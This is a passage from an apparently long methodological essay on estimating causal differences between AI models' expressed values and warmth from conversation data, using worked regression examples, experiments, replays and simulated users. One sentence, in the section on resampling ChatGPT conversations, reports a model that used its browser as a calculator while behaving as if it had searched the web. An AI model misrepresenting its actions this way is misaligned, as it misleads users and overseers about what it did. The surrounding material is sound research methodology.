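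| Past use | Affects which model people pick and how they write to it | For a permanent replacement, count only use from before the replacement |
| Task, topic and values in the opening message | Affect the replies and reveal something about the user's disposition | The labeller must see only that message |

It is unclear whether to adjust for plan and date. If they affect only the choice of model, adjusting for them magnifies the remaining bias, though by only about 10% if the effect has a strength of 0.3. VanderWeele thinks analysts rarely know enough to be sure that a variable has no other link to the outcome. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, add that adjusting for a variable with only a weak link to the outcome can also magnify bias. Adjusting for plan makes sense because people who pay for a model probably use it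 for different things than people who don't. The date matters more in a sample that covers a year than in one that covers two weeks. If the default model changed during those two weeks, the analyst should run the comparison with and without adjusting for date.

VanderWeele's advice on timing also applies to past use of AI models. In a study of exercise and heart disease, body weight may be either a cause or a result of not exercising. Researchers with repeated surveys can control for weight and exercise as recorded in an earlier survey. If a company can link a user's conversations without exposing them, it can similarly control for the models the user talked to before and the values the user expressed to them.

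Analysts should not use the data to choose the controls. One common method keeps any control that changes the estimate by more than 10%. User-expressed values over the whole transcript change the estimate by 85% in the worked example, so they would pass this test, but much of that change is the model's own effect. With 300,000 conversations, analysts also have less need to shorten the list of controls, because they can usually fit all of them and the models in one regression.

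### Keeping one model or switching midway

A confounder has to be related to which model a person uses. If someone picks a model once and keeps it, nothing they write later can affect that choice, so later messages create no new confounding. Those messages, such as the worrier's mention of the mortgage, may still reflect a difference between users that was there from the start, but the remedy is better information from before the first reply.

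The problem changes if the user can switch models midway. Suppose model A irritates some people, who write a curt message and then switch to model B. The curt message affects which model replies next, so it confounds the second choice of model. It is also a result of the first choice, so adjusting for it removes part of A's effect.

Medical researchers call this treatment-confounder feedback. *Handling time varying confounding in observational research* gives the example of testosterone levels, which may reflect a patient's earlier treatment and affect later treatment. Evidence for Action's *Methods Notes* (2021) warn that regression, stratification and matching all give biased estimates in this situation.

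Inverse probability weighting can solve the problem. Suppose 1,000 people start with A, and after its first reply 400 of them write curtly and 600 write in a friendly way. Then 300 of the curt users switch to B, and everyone else stays. A's second reply is warm to 30% of curt users and 70% of friendly ones, so 450 of the 700 people who stay (64%) get a warm reply. If nobody had switched, the figure would have been 54%.

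Only one curt user in four stayed, so the analyst counts each of them four times:

(4 × 30 + 420) / 1,000 = 54%

The analyst then does the same for people who started with B and compares the two weighted rates. This works if the curt users who left resembled the curt users who stayed in everything else that affects the reply. A simpler option is to classify each conversation by the model that gave the first reply, even if the user later switched. That measures the effect of starting with B instead of A, which may be all someone choosing a default model needs to know.

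### Four estimates from the same data

The choice of controls can completely change the result. In the worked example, when users have the same disposition and express the same warmth, B's replies are 0.10 warmer than A's. B also leads users to express 0.4 more warmth than A does. Each point of expressed warmth adds 0.5 to the warmth of the replies. Each point of disposition *U* adds 1 to expressed warmth and, by other routes, another 0.6 to the warmth of the replies. Suppose also that *U* averages 0.5 higher among B's users than among A's, and that the opening-message label *V*₀ measures *U* perfectly.

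| Controls | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.5) + 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Whole-transcript values *V* | 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Opening-message values *V*₀ | 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.30 |
| *V*₀ and *V* | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Without controls, the estimate includes the effects of everything that differs between the two groups. B's users express 0.9 more warmth, 0.4 because of B and 0.5 because of their disposition. This extra warmth adds 0.45 to the replies, and the users' disposition adds another 0.30 in other ways.

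Controlling for *V*₀ compares users with the same disposition. The estimate then equals the total effect, which is B's direct advantage of 0.10 plus the 0.20 that comes from drawing out warmth. Adding *V* to the regression also holds expressed warmth fixed, which removes the 0.20 and leaves only the direct effect.

Controlling for *V* alone takes more working out. Among A's users who express a warmth of *v*, the expected disposition is 0.5*v*. B's users start 0.5 higher in disposition and express 0.9 more warmth on average, so their expected disposition at the same *v* is:

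0.5 + 0.5 × (*v* − 0.9) = 0.05 + 0.5*v*

They are therefore 0.05 higher in disposition than A's users who express the same warmth, which adds 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 to the direct effect. The result of 0.13 looks like a good estimate of the direct effect only because confounding adds 0.15 and collider bias subtracts 0.12, so the two errors almost cancel.

With the noisy opening-message label, whose reliability of 0.5 gave an estimate of 0.575, controlling for both variables gives 0.12.

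### Estimating the direct effect step by step

Controlling for *V*₀ and *V* gave the correct direct effect because, in that example, nothing else that the model changed affected both the user's values and the replies. In a real conversation, though, the warmth of the first reply, *Y*₁, affects what the user writes next, *V*₁. It also affects the second reply, *Y*₂, because the model tends to continue in the tone it has set.

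Consider a new example in which users are alike at the start. B's first reply is 0.4 warmer than A's. The user's next message follows the first reply point for point, with some noise, and the second reply depends on everything before it:

*Y*₁ = 0.4*M* + noise

*V*₁ = *Y*₁ + noise

*Y*₂ = 0.10*M* + 0.5*Y*₁ + 0.5*V*₁ + noise

Each noise term has a variance of 1. If we hold the user's message fixed, switching from A to B makes the second reply 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30 warmer. This is the direct effect with respect to *V*₁, and it includes the part that passes through the model's own first reply because only the user's message is fixed.

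| Method | Estimated direct effect |
|---|---|
| Regression on *M* and *V*₁ | 0.20 |
| Regression on *M*, *V*₁ and *Y*₁ | 0.10 |
| Sequential g-estimation | 0.30 |

A regression that omits *Y*₁ fails to control for a common cause of *V*₁ and *Y*₂. Among users who write equally warm messages, B's first replies were only 0.2 warmer than A's instead of 0.4, so the estimate is too low by 0.5 × 0.2. Including *Y*₁ removes the effect that passes through the first reply, so neither regression gives 0.30.

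Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016), in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, recommend sequential g-estimation, a method from biostatistics that uses the two kinds of variable at different stages:

1. Regress *Y*₂ on *M*, *V*₁, *Y*₁ and the controls from before the first reply. Keep only the coefficient for *V*₁, which is 0.5 here.
2. Subtract the contribution of the user's message from each outcome, giving *Y*₂ − 0.5*V*₁.
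3. Regress this new outcome on *M* and the controls from before the first reply, leaving out *V*₁ and *Y*₁. The coefficient for *M* is the direct effect. In the example, it is the total effect of 0.50 minus 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.30.
4. Repeat the first three steps on many resampled datasets to get a standard error that includes the uncertainty from step 1. If people contribute several conversations each, resample people.

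Subtracting 0.5*V*₁ effectively sets every user's expressed warmth to zero. If the analyst first subtracts the average from *V*₁, the adjustment sets warmth to its average instead, which is easier to interpret when the models respond differently to warm and cool messages.

Acharya and colleagues use the method to study whether the historical use of the plough reduced women's role in politics. The total effect on women's share of political positions is −2.1 percentage points and is not statistically significant. With national income held at its average, the direct effect is −4.8 points, and its confidence interval excludes zero. The total effect may be smaller because the plough also made countries richer, which offset some of its direct effect.

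Most of the method's assumptions are doubtful for conversation data. The method requires the analyst to measure every common cause of the model and the reply, and every common cause of the user's message and the reply. The user's disposition may violate both requirements, since a mention of money trouble can accompany an expressed value and change the reply without being recorded in any label. The method also assumes that the effect of *V*₁ doesn't depend on *Y*₁, but a model that has already offered comfort may answer a worried message differently from one that hasn't.

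The regression in step 1 should also let the effect of *V*₁ vary by model, because in the simulations by Liscio and colleagues, the same push from a user had different results with different models. The analyst would then report the direct effect at several levels of user-expressed warmth.

The method also needs a separate label for each message instead of one for the whole transcript. For a third or fourth reply, the analyst must repeat the first two steps for each earlier user message, starting with the latest. Errors can accumulate with each repetition, so the second reply is the best place to begin.

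### Verdicts on the usual controls

The same label can be a good control for one effect and a bad control for another. The direct effect in the next table is relative to user-expressed values.

| Control | Total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| User values in the opening message | Adjust | Adjust |
| User values in later messages | Do not adjust | Hold fixed by sequential g-estimation |
| Task | Adjust for the opening task only | Adjust for the opening task; use later changes of task only in step 1 |
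| Topic | Adjust for the opening topic only | Adjust for the opening topic; use later changes of topic only in step 1 |
| Language | Adjust, if the comparison is between models | Adjust, if the comparison is between models |
| Conversation length | Do not adjust or filter | Use the length so far only in step 1; do not use the final length |
| Response type | Do not adjust | Do not adjust |

When a study compares languages rather than models, language is the exposure, so it can't also be a control. The number of later turns is unsuitable even for step 1, because a reply can affect whether the user writes again.

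Response type is unsuitable as a control for either effect because it describes the reply. Cinelli and colleagues illustrate the problem with a puzzle from economic history, in which the average height of men in nineteenth-century Britain and the United States appeared to fall while the economy and childhood nutrition improved. Some of the data came from soldiers. Taller men may have had better civilian opportunities, which left shorter men to enlist, so studying only soldiers selects men partly by height, the outcome being measured. An analyst who studies only "strong support" conversations similarly selects them by what the model replied.

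The rule against controlling for an effect of the outcome has one exception. A test for zero effect remains valid if the exposure can affect the control only through the outcome. Response type doesn't meet this condition, because the model can also affect it through the values the user expresses. If the user expresses none, the model has nothing to support or resist.

### How strong would the bias have to be?

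Even if a published study reports only estimates that control for the whole transcript, a reader can work out how strong the hidden influences would have to be to change the conclusion.

Collider bias in the worked example was −*adδ*, where *aδ* is the gap in disposition that the control creates and *d* is the effect of disposition on the replies. *Why Does Parental Divorce Lower Children's Educational Attainment?* assesses hidden confounding in a similar way, multiplying the hidden factor's association with children's education by the difference in how common the factor is between children of divorced parents and other children. If distress made replies 0.5σ warmer and, among users who expressed the same values, 30% of one model's users were distressed compared with 20% of another's, the bias would be 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05σ.

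For Anthropic's 2026 comparison, suppose that *Y* is in standard deviations, *d* is 0.4 and *δ* is 0.5. Sonnet 4.6's published lean towards warmth is 0.17σ, measured from the average of all the conversations, so *a* is how much more warmth Sonnet 4.6 draws out than the average model in the study. Setting *a* × 0.4 × 0.5 equal to this lean gives *a* = 0.85. With *b* equal to 1, the standard deviation of *V* among one model's users is √2, so 0.85 is about 0.6 standard deviations of *V*.

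| Lean to produce or cancel | Required *a* | In standard deviations of *V* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08σ | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.17σ | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0.24σ | 1.20 | 0.85 |

A difference of 0.6 standard deviations would be large for models from the same family. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, even talking to a chatbot instead of reading fixed text shifted people's priorities by less. So collider bias alone probably did not produce the larger published leans, but it could account for much of the smallest.

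The sign of the bias makes it even less likely that the bias created Sonnet 4.6's warmth. The bias is negative for a model that draws out warmth, so it could have created this result only if Sonnet 4.6 drew out 0.6 standard deviations less warmth than average, which is hard to reconcile with its jokes and comfort.

This calculation depends on guesses for *d* and *δ*, and doubling *d* halves the influence required. It also leaves out noisy labels, differences between the models' users, and the part of the total effect that the control removes even without a collider. The last omission matters most to someone who wants the total effect. If each point of user-expressed warmth adds 0.3σ to the replies, the control shifts the estimate by *a* × (0.3 + 0.2). A shift of 0.17σ then requires an *a* of only 0.34, or about a quarter of a standard deviation of *V*.

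An analyst can allow for users' choice of model by calculating both biases for a range of plausible values. With *g* as the difference in average disposition, the errors in estimating the total effect are:

- without controls: *g*(*bc* + *d*)
- controlling for *V*: *dg*(1 − *bδ*) − *a*(*c* + *dδ*)

Groenwold, Palmer and Tilling (2021) use this approach in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust? When a "Confounder" Is Only Measured After Exposure*. One of their examples is a study of blood sugar and blood pressure that measured body mass index two months after blood sugar. They chose ten plausible values for each of five relationships and compared the bias with and without adjustment in all 100,000 combinations. Adjusting gave the smaller bias in 82.7% of them. In another example, about literacy in primary schools, not adjusting gave the smaller bias. They conclude that neither estimate is unbiased in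 general, so an analyst limited to these two choices needs to justify the values used in the calculation.

Other tools test whether hidden differences between users could explain a result. Inoue and colleagues recommend the robustness value for linear regression. For the 0.27σ gap in warmth between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it would be about 13%. To reduce the gap to zero, hidden differences would have to explain that share of the remaining variation both in which model people used and in the warmth of the replies.

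They also recommend the E-value, which works with ratios. If warm replies are 1.2 times as common with model B, the E-value is about 1.7, so a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of at least 1.7 with both the model and warm replies to explain the difference away. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) extends this reasoning to direct effects. The method also needs only two numbers and makes no assumption about the form of the regression. But the robustness value and the ordinary E-value assume the existing controls are valid, so a high value cannot make up for controlling for something the model changed.

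### Testing the adjustment on an outcome the model could not affect

A negative-control outcome gives the analyst a comparison whose correct answer is known to be zero. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, require that the exposure not affect this outcome and that the outcome share the sources of bias that affect the real one. If a difference in this outcome remains after adjustment, something other than the exposure is producing it.

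Suppose everyone used an older model, C, last month and has since chosen between A and B. That choice can't have affected the warmth of C's earlier replies, but the differences between users that confound the comparison of A and B would have. In the worked example, if C responds to people as A and B do, each point of disposition makes its replies 1.1 warmer. B's users are 0.5 higher in disposition than A's, so C's replies to them were 0.55 warmer. The unadjusted estimate of 0.85 includes the same 0.55 of confounding.

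Controlling for a perfect label of the opening message reduces the false difference to zero, while controlling for a label with a reliability of 0.5 leaves a difference of 0.275. The analyst could subtract the remaining difference from the main estimate, but only by assuming that disposition affects replies from all three models equally. The test also fails if people chose B because C had been cold to them, since C's replies would then have influenced the choice.

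Features of the opening message, such as whether the person greets the model or makes spelling mistakes, can also serve as negative controls if the analyst hasn't already adjusted for them. They are easier to obtain than past conversations but may be weaker predictors of how warmly a model would reply.

A result near zero doesn't guarantee that the adjustment works. *Negative controls* warns that opposing biases can cancel out. In the worked example, controlling for whole-transcript values reduces the difference in C's replies from 0.55 to 0.055. This seems to remove 90% of the confounding, but the same control gives an estimate of 0.13 when the total effect is 0.30. The test can't detect that the control has removed part of B's effect, because B had no effect on C's replies.

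Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what counts as a null result. In a sample of 300,000, a difference of 0.01σ may be statistically significant but too small to matter, so the threshold should be a minimum difference, such as 0.02σ.

With many negative controls, the analyst can also estimate how large systematic errors usually are. Suppose 50 features of the opening message show adjusted differences that average 0.01σ, with a standard deviation of 0.04σ. A lean of 0.08σ would then be 1.75 standard deviations from the average error, so it would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level, even if its random error were only 0.003σ. This calculation assumes the errors roughly follow a bell curve and the error in the real outcome comes from the same distribution.

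### What to report

*Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a widely used set of guidelines, asks researchers to give unadjusted and adjusted estimates with their precision, and to explain why they chose each control. Inoue and colleagues note that when a variable could be either a confounder or a mediator, researchers sometimes report results both with and without it. A comparison of models should include:

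- the effect sought, including which model replaces which, for which users, and what the comparison holds fixed
- the causal diagram, with the part of the conversation that each label describes and the reasons for leaving out any doubtful arrows
- an estimate with no controls
- an estimate with controls from the opening message and earlier
- an estimate with whole-transcript controls in place of the opening-message ones
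- the sensitivity analysis and any negative-control results, with the threshold chosen in advance

All three estimates should use the same conversations and the same standard deviation, so that only the controls differ.

The gap between the last two estimates can differ from the part of the model's effect that passes through users. Acharya and colleagues warn that researchers often control for a variable on the causal path to see whether an effect disappears, and that this can give biased answers. In the worked example, the part that passes through users is 0.20, but the gap is 0.17 with a perfect opening-message label and about 0.45 with one whose reliability is 0.5.

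A large gap between the two estimates is a warning that the result depends on when the analyst measured the controls, but it does not measure mediation. A gap can appear even when the model has no influence on its users. If *a* were zero, the noisy label would give 0.375 and the whole-transcript control 0.25. The estimates can also agree when the model does influence its users. With a perfect label and an *a* of about 0.19, both would be 0.19, although about half of B's total effect would pass through its users.

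## Using experiments and replays that need fewer controls

Adjustment is limited by what the analyst knows about users. By choosing which model answers, or by sending the same text to several models, a researcher can remove most of the differences between users without measuring them.

### Random assignment

If a coin toss decides which model a person talks to, the two groups of users differ in average disposition only by chance. The difference in average warmth between the models then estimates the total effect without any controls. Controlling for variables measured before the assignment can make this estimate more precise, but adding controls from later turns would bias it. In the worked example, adjusting for users' expressed warmth gave an estimate of −0.02 when the true effect was 0.30, even with random assignment.

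The researcher can randomly assign a model to each conversation or to each user. If assignment is by conversation, the same person talks to both models and carries habits learned from both into later chats. If it is by user, each person learns habits from only one model. Suppose that after a month, B's users express 0.2 more warmth in their opening messages than A's users do. Each point of expressed warmth adds 0.5 to the replies, so the total effect grows from 0.30 to 0.40. Assigning by user would yield the 0.40, which a company needs to know before replacing a model permanently, but adjusting for the opening messages of these later conversations would remove the extra 0.10. Assigning by conversation would still yield 0.30.

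*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Agnes AI, a Singapore-based chat platform. In December 2025, the platform randomly assigned 9,586 new users to either a warm or a neutral persona for 18 days. Both personas used the same language model with different instructions. The researchers classified each user message as requesting a task, socialising or seeking knowledge.

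The warm persona increased the number of exchanges by 24% and made the mix of purposes more varied. It also increased the number of later sessions that opened with socialising by 49%, compared with 12% for those that opened with a task. The effect on the number of sessions grew from 3% in the first six days to 30% in the last six.

This is experimental evidence that an assistant's manner can change both what a conversation is about and how people open the next one. A task label taken from the whole transcript would therefore be partly a result of the persona. For this reason, Li and colleagues grouped users by the opening message of their first session rather than by the most common purpose over the session, which "may itself be influenced by the assigned persona". However, the experiment didn't measure values, and a persona designed to be warm probably differs more from a neutral one than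 two versions of Claude differ from each other.

Assigning models by user requires a larger sample, because conversations with the same person resemble one another. With *m* conversations per user and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Suppose a trial has 500 users per model and five conversations per user, with *ρ* = 0.2. Each model's 2,500 conversations provide about as much information as 1,390 independent ones, and the difference between models has a standard error of about 0.04σ. Such a trial would easily detect the 0.38σ gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but would often miss a difference of 0.08σ.

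People also drop out of experiments. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) recruited 2,539 people to use specially created accounts for a month, and 981 finished. If people leave because of the model they were given, those who finish with one model are no longer comparable to those who finish with another. On a live platform, people may switch models instead of leaving. The analyst should still compare everyone by the model they were first assigned, which measures the effect of being given a model, not of using it throughout.

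### Replaying messages through several models

A researcher can also send the same real opening messages to every model and compare the first replies. Because each model receives identical text, differences between users can't explain the result. This identifies the model's effect on the first reply, which is also its total effect in conversations with a single exchange.

Replays are cheap and precise. If two models' scores on the same message have a correlation of 0.5, replaying 5,000 messages gives a standard error of about 0.014σ for the mean difference between the models, less than half that of the 1,000-person trial. Replays fail when they lack something the original model received, such as an attached file or saved instructions, and they can't show what happens after the first reply.

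To study later replies, the researcher can replay a longer recorded conversation. The result depends on how much of the conversation the researcher keeps, as the example used for sequential g-estimation shows. In that example, B's first reply is 0.4 warmer than A's, the user then sends another message, and the second reply depends on everything before it.

| What the researcher does | What both models have in common | Difference in the second reply |
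|---|---|---|
| Assigns the model at random | The same kinds of users and opening messages | 0.50 |
| Replays the user's messages and regenerates both replies | The user's messages | 0.30 |
| Replays the conversation and regenerates only the last reply | Everything before the last reply | 0.10 |

Regenerating both replies gives the direct effect with respect to user-expressed values, without a regression. But the user's second message responded to the original first reply and may make little sense after the new one. Regenerating only the last reply avoids that mismatch, but the direct effect is then for a history that another model helped write. If A wrote the first reply, B has to continue from it as if B had written it.

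Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, tested how much the conversation history affects whether a model's final answer passes. In their benchmark, a simulated user changes the requirements over several turns, and a model passes or fails on its final answer. They selected cases where one model had passed and another had failed, then gave one model the other's full history and had it write only the final answer. Its result changed to match the other model's in about 60% of cases. When models reused their own earlier histories, the result never changed.

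The models already disagreed in these cases, so the figure is probably lower for ordinary conversations. The experiment also measured whether the models passed a test, rather than which values they expressed. Still, if A's history makes B answer more like A, a replay that uses only A's histories will understate the difference between the models. A fairer test uses histories from both models and reports the results separately, much as the prompt-adaptation experiment did with image prompts.

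The average influence of earlier replies may be small. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced all but the last of a model's replies with the word "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's recorded messages. Across 2,973 conversations, this raised average performance by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's estimates hold those messages fixed, so they exclude any change in what users would have written. For one model, the paper also replayed unedited conversations, because regenerating a reply can itself change the result. A study of values should likewise regenerate the original model's replies instead of comparing new replies with recorded ones.

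### Resampling ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI regenerates single replies to predict how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers picked user messages at random, kept the conversation up to that point, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, the researchers compared the predictions with the rates in real use.

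Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. Tests built from prompts that had previously caused trouble did so in 7 of 13. The replays were less reliable at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, their predictions were more accurate than a no-change forecast in only 11 of 20 categories. The worst error was for a model using its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

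To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue both its own conversations and those of GPT-5.2. Differences between the replay software and the live product caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the predictions in preliminary experiments, though the researchers acknowledge that replaying one turn may miss how users and models adapt to each other.

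This is some evidence that such feedback has little effect on the rate of rare misbehaviour. It is much weaker evidence about values, where the differences of interest are smaller. If 20% of replies show warmth, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations raises that to 24%, a factor of only 1.2. An error of that size would be hard to detect in a study whose estimates are often off by a factor of two.

### Changes of default model

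When a company changes its default model, many people start using a new model without choosing it. If everyone switched and nothing else changed, comparing conversations before and after the switch would give the total effect of replacing the model.

Some people keep using the old model when the default changes. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, and that OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users objected. An analyst can allow for people who don't move by dividing the drop in average warmth by the rise in the new model's share of conversations. If the share rises by 60 percentage points and average warmth falls by 0.12σ, the drop among those who moved is 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20σ. This estimate doesn't cover people who stayed with the old model, who may have cared most about its warmth.

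The calculation assumes that the date affects the replies only through the choice of model, but people's requests also change over time. Among Bing Copilot users in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), looking up information fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days of the study to 49.2% in the last ten. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's release than between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

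A company may also change several things at once. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) sent chatbots the same prompts every day. When Mistral moved its chatbot to a new interface in September 2026, the average length of the chatbot's comments on presidential actions nearly tripled in a single step. Users could not have caused this, because the prompts were fixed. But Mistral did not state which model the interface's "Think" setting used, so the study could not separate the effect of a new model from the effect of new settings.

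Analysts can check a before-and-after comparison with an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before the change, the immediate jump, and any change in the trend afterwards. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used one to study forum posts around the release of GPT-5. In conversation data, a sudden jump would point to the new model's replies, while a gradual change could come from users' habits or a background trend. Analysts can also follow the same people over time, as *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) did to separate changes in behaviour from changes in who was using the product.

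A study that follows the same people over time still needs a comparison group if those people might have changed anyway. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to either personalised or ordinary models for five days. Their views of the AI's competence and usefulness changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. In a before-and-after study of the personalised models alone, those changes could have looked like effects of personalisation.

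A comparison group helps remove such trends. Suppose average warmth falls by 0.15σ among free users, who get a new default, and by 0.05σ among subscribers, who keep the old one. The estimated effect of the new default is a fall of 0.10σ, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

The length of the comparison matters too. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found, in about 140,000 WildChat sessions, that people settle into ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions. Those who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began experimenting again. They chose to move, and the researchers say their data cannot support causal claims. But if the same happens after a default change, the first weeks will show people using old habits with a new model. Waiting for new habits to form gives unrelated trends more time to affect the result.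 A company can avoid much of this problem by first giving the new default to a random subset of its users.

### Simulated users

A researcher can have a language model play the user in long conversations with every model under study. This costs little and uses no one's private data. The researcher can also give the simulator the same persona each time, so the design looks like a perfect experiment.

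Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that an experiment with simulated users is closer to an observational study. A persona such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most of the person unspecified, and the simulator fills in the rest from the conversation. For example, the simulator may play a serious athlete when the model being tested is a health coach that uses technical terms, and someone less active when the coach talks more generally. The model then affects the simulated user's disposition *U*, including traits that would be fixed in a real person. In the worked example, if B's simulated users drift 0.2 higher in disposition than A's, the estimated effect is 0.30 + 1.1 × 0.2 = 0.52 instead of 0.30.

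The researchers tested for drift using negative-control outcomes, which were traits that the treatment should not change. They gave simulators an age and a sex, had them discuss a book or film with an assistant that was biased for or against it, and then asked them for details such as race, citizenship and political party. In a separate survey experiment, simulated people read a leading statement before answering. The test compares the distribution of answers under the two treatments. For a yes-or-no trait, the measure is the difference between the two percentages.

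Most of the models showed substantial drift, although two of the smaller ones showed very little in the film experiment. Most of these experiments used 30 conversations per persona under each treatment. With samples of that size, the rate of an evenly split yes-or-no trait would differ between treatments by about 10 percentage points on average by chance alone. Comparing two sets of conversations with the same assistant would provide a baseline for this chance difference.

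To reduce drift, the researchers asked the simulated users about further traits, picked one set of answers at random from the two treatments, and added it to the persona used in both. They repeated this over several rounds. Drift fell in the survey experiment and for many models in the other two, but it barely changed for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated treatment effects changed in the early rounds and then settled. Adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased drift for several models, while adding religion and questions tailored to the experiment tended to reduce it. Lin and colleagues warn that a stable estimate may still be biased, and that a badly chosen negative control can fail to reveal drift.

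Writing a trait into the persona may not hold it fixed either. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed a simulated person's attitude to one thing, such as risk, and checked whether an unrelated choice, such as the colour of a phone case, changed too. The unrelated choice shifted noticeably in at most 3.6% of 477 scenarios when the prompt stated a definite preference about it, but in 37.7% to 76.3%, depending on the model, when the prompt stated no preference. They call this difference the neutrality gap. In simulated investment decisions, irrelevant colour labels changed the estimated effect of risk attitude by 25.5 percentage points.

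Ren and colleagues varied the persona but not the assistant, so their figures don't measure how far simulated users would drift between two assistants. The figures do show a limit of the remedy. Many real people have no settled preference between a warm reply and a brisk one, and saying so in the prompt may not keep the simulated person neutral.

Chen and colleagues constrain the simulated user with fixed rules. A language model interprets each reply from the model being tested, the rules determine what the simulated user does next, and a language model puts that into words. This gives the researcher more control, but the rules contain the researcher's assumptions about how people react, and the study was supposed to find out how people react. Simulations are useful for testing the labels and planning the sample size, but only real users can show how much a model changes what people say.

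### A branching study

Random assignment and replays work best together, because each supplies something the other lacks:

1. The user sends an opening message without knowing which model will answer.
2. The system records everything the model will receive, then assigns A or B at random.
3. The conversation runs its course.
4. The researcher replays the opening message through both models several times.
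5. A labeller that isn't told which model wrote the replies labels the replayed first replies and the full conversations.
6. For a sample of conversations that continued, the researcher replays the user's later messages through both models and regenerates every reply.

Researchers can check the replay against the first replies in the live conversations. If B is 0.40 warmer than A in the live first replies but only 0.25 warmer in the replayed ones, and chance can't explain the gap, the replay software probably differs from the live product.

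The researcher can then compare how much the models differ in the first reply with how much they differ over the whole conversation. In the two-reply example, B is 0.40 warmer in the first reply and 0.50 warmer in the second, or 0.45 on average. The 0.05 gap between the average and the first reply shows that the models differ more as the conversation continues, but it does not measure how much of the effect passes through users.

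The 0.50 in the second reply has three parts: 0.10 from how B answers the same history, 0.20 from B continuing the tone of its own first reply, and 0.20 from the warmer message it drew from the user. Replaying the user's messages gives 0.30, which leaves 0.20 for the user's influence. The subtraction works because the effects in this example are additive. If B responds more strongly to warm messages than A does, the answer depends on whether the messages come from A's conversations or B's, so the researcher should report the two results separately.

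Later turns can also differ for reasons unrelated to the values users express. Someone may ask for feedback on a plan and then for a formal email, and the models may differ more on one task than the other. Models can also drift without pressure from the user, as Liscio and colleagues found. A comparison of second replies includes only people who kept writing, so it can undo the balance the coin toss created, just as a filter on conversation length can. Giving every conversation one score, including those that ended after one reply, keeps the groups intact. The score should be an average over replies, because a label for whether warmth appears anywhere in the conversation would favour the model with longer conversations.

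### Consent and access

Only the company that runs a product can assign its users to models or link one person's conversations over time. Assignment changes what people experience, so it raises a question of consent that replays mostly avoid. An internal ethics board approved the trial in *Tailored to you*. Afterwards, the researchers told participants the trial's purpose and which version they had used, and participants could ask for their data to be deleted.

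Replayed answers never reach users, but researchers still reuse what users wrote. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details. They also excluded temporary chats and business accounts. Both models receive the same text in a replay, so these exclusions don't favor either one, but the results may not apply to people whose conversations were left out.

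Outside researchers can run replays on WildChat, whose users agreed to have their conversations published. OpenAI has regenerated the last reply in roughly 100,000 of these conversations with five models. Williams and colleagues found that predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent ChatGPT conversations. Studies of values can most safely use the opening messages, because the rest of each conversation includes replies written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

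In 2026, Anthropic tried another kind of access, described in its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations for the Anthropic Insights tool to answer. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not block unfavourable findings.

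The Oxford group's early results show why this access is not enough to settle questions of cause. Users were more positive when Claude was warmer, but the warmth could have cheered people up, or cheerful people could have drawn warmer replies. METR had a better opportunity to study a model's effect because Anthropic chose a sampling period that included a Claude release. METR could compare usage before and after the release, though with the usual problems of such comparisons. Each study drew its own random sample, and the pilot did not support research over time, so none of the groups could follow a user's habits across conversations.

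The tool can count the user's messages in each conversation, so an outside group could ask for the distribution of conversation lengths by model, which Anthropic's post on values omitted. Labeling the opening message fairly would require changing the procedure, because Claude normally reads the whole conversation before answering a question about it.

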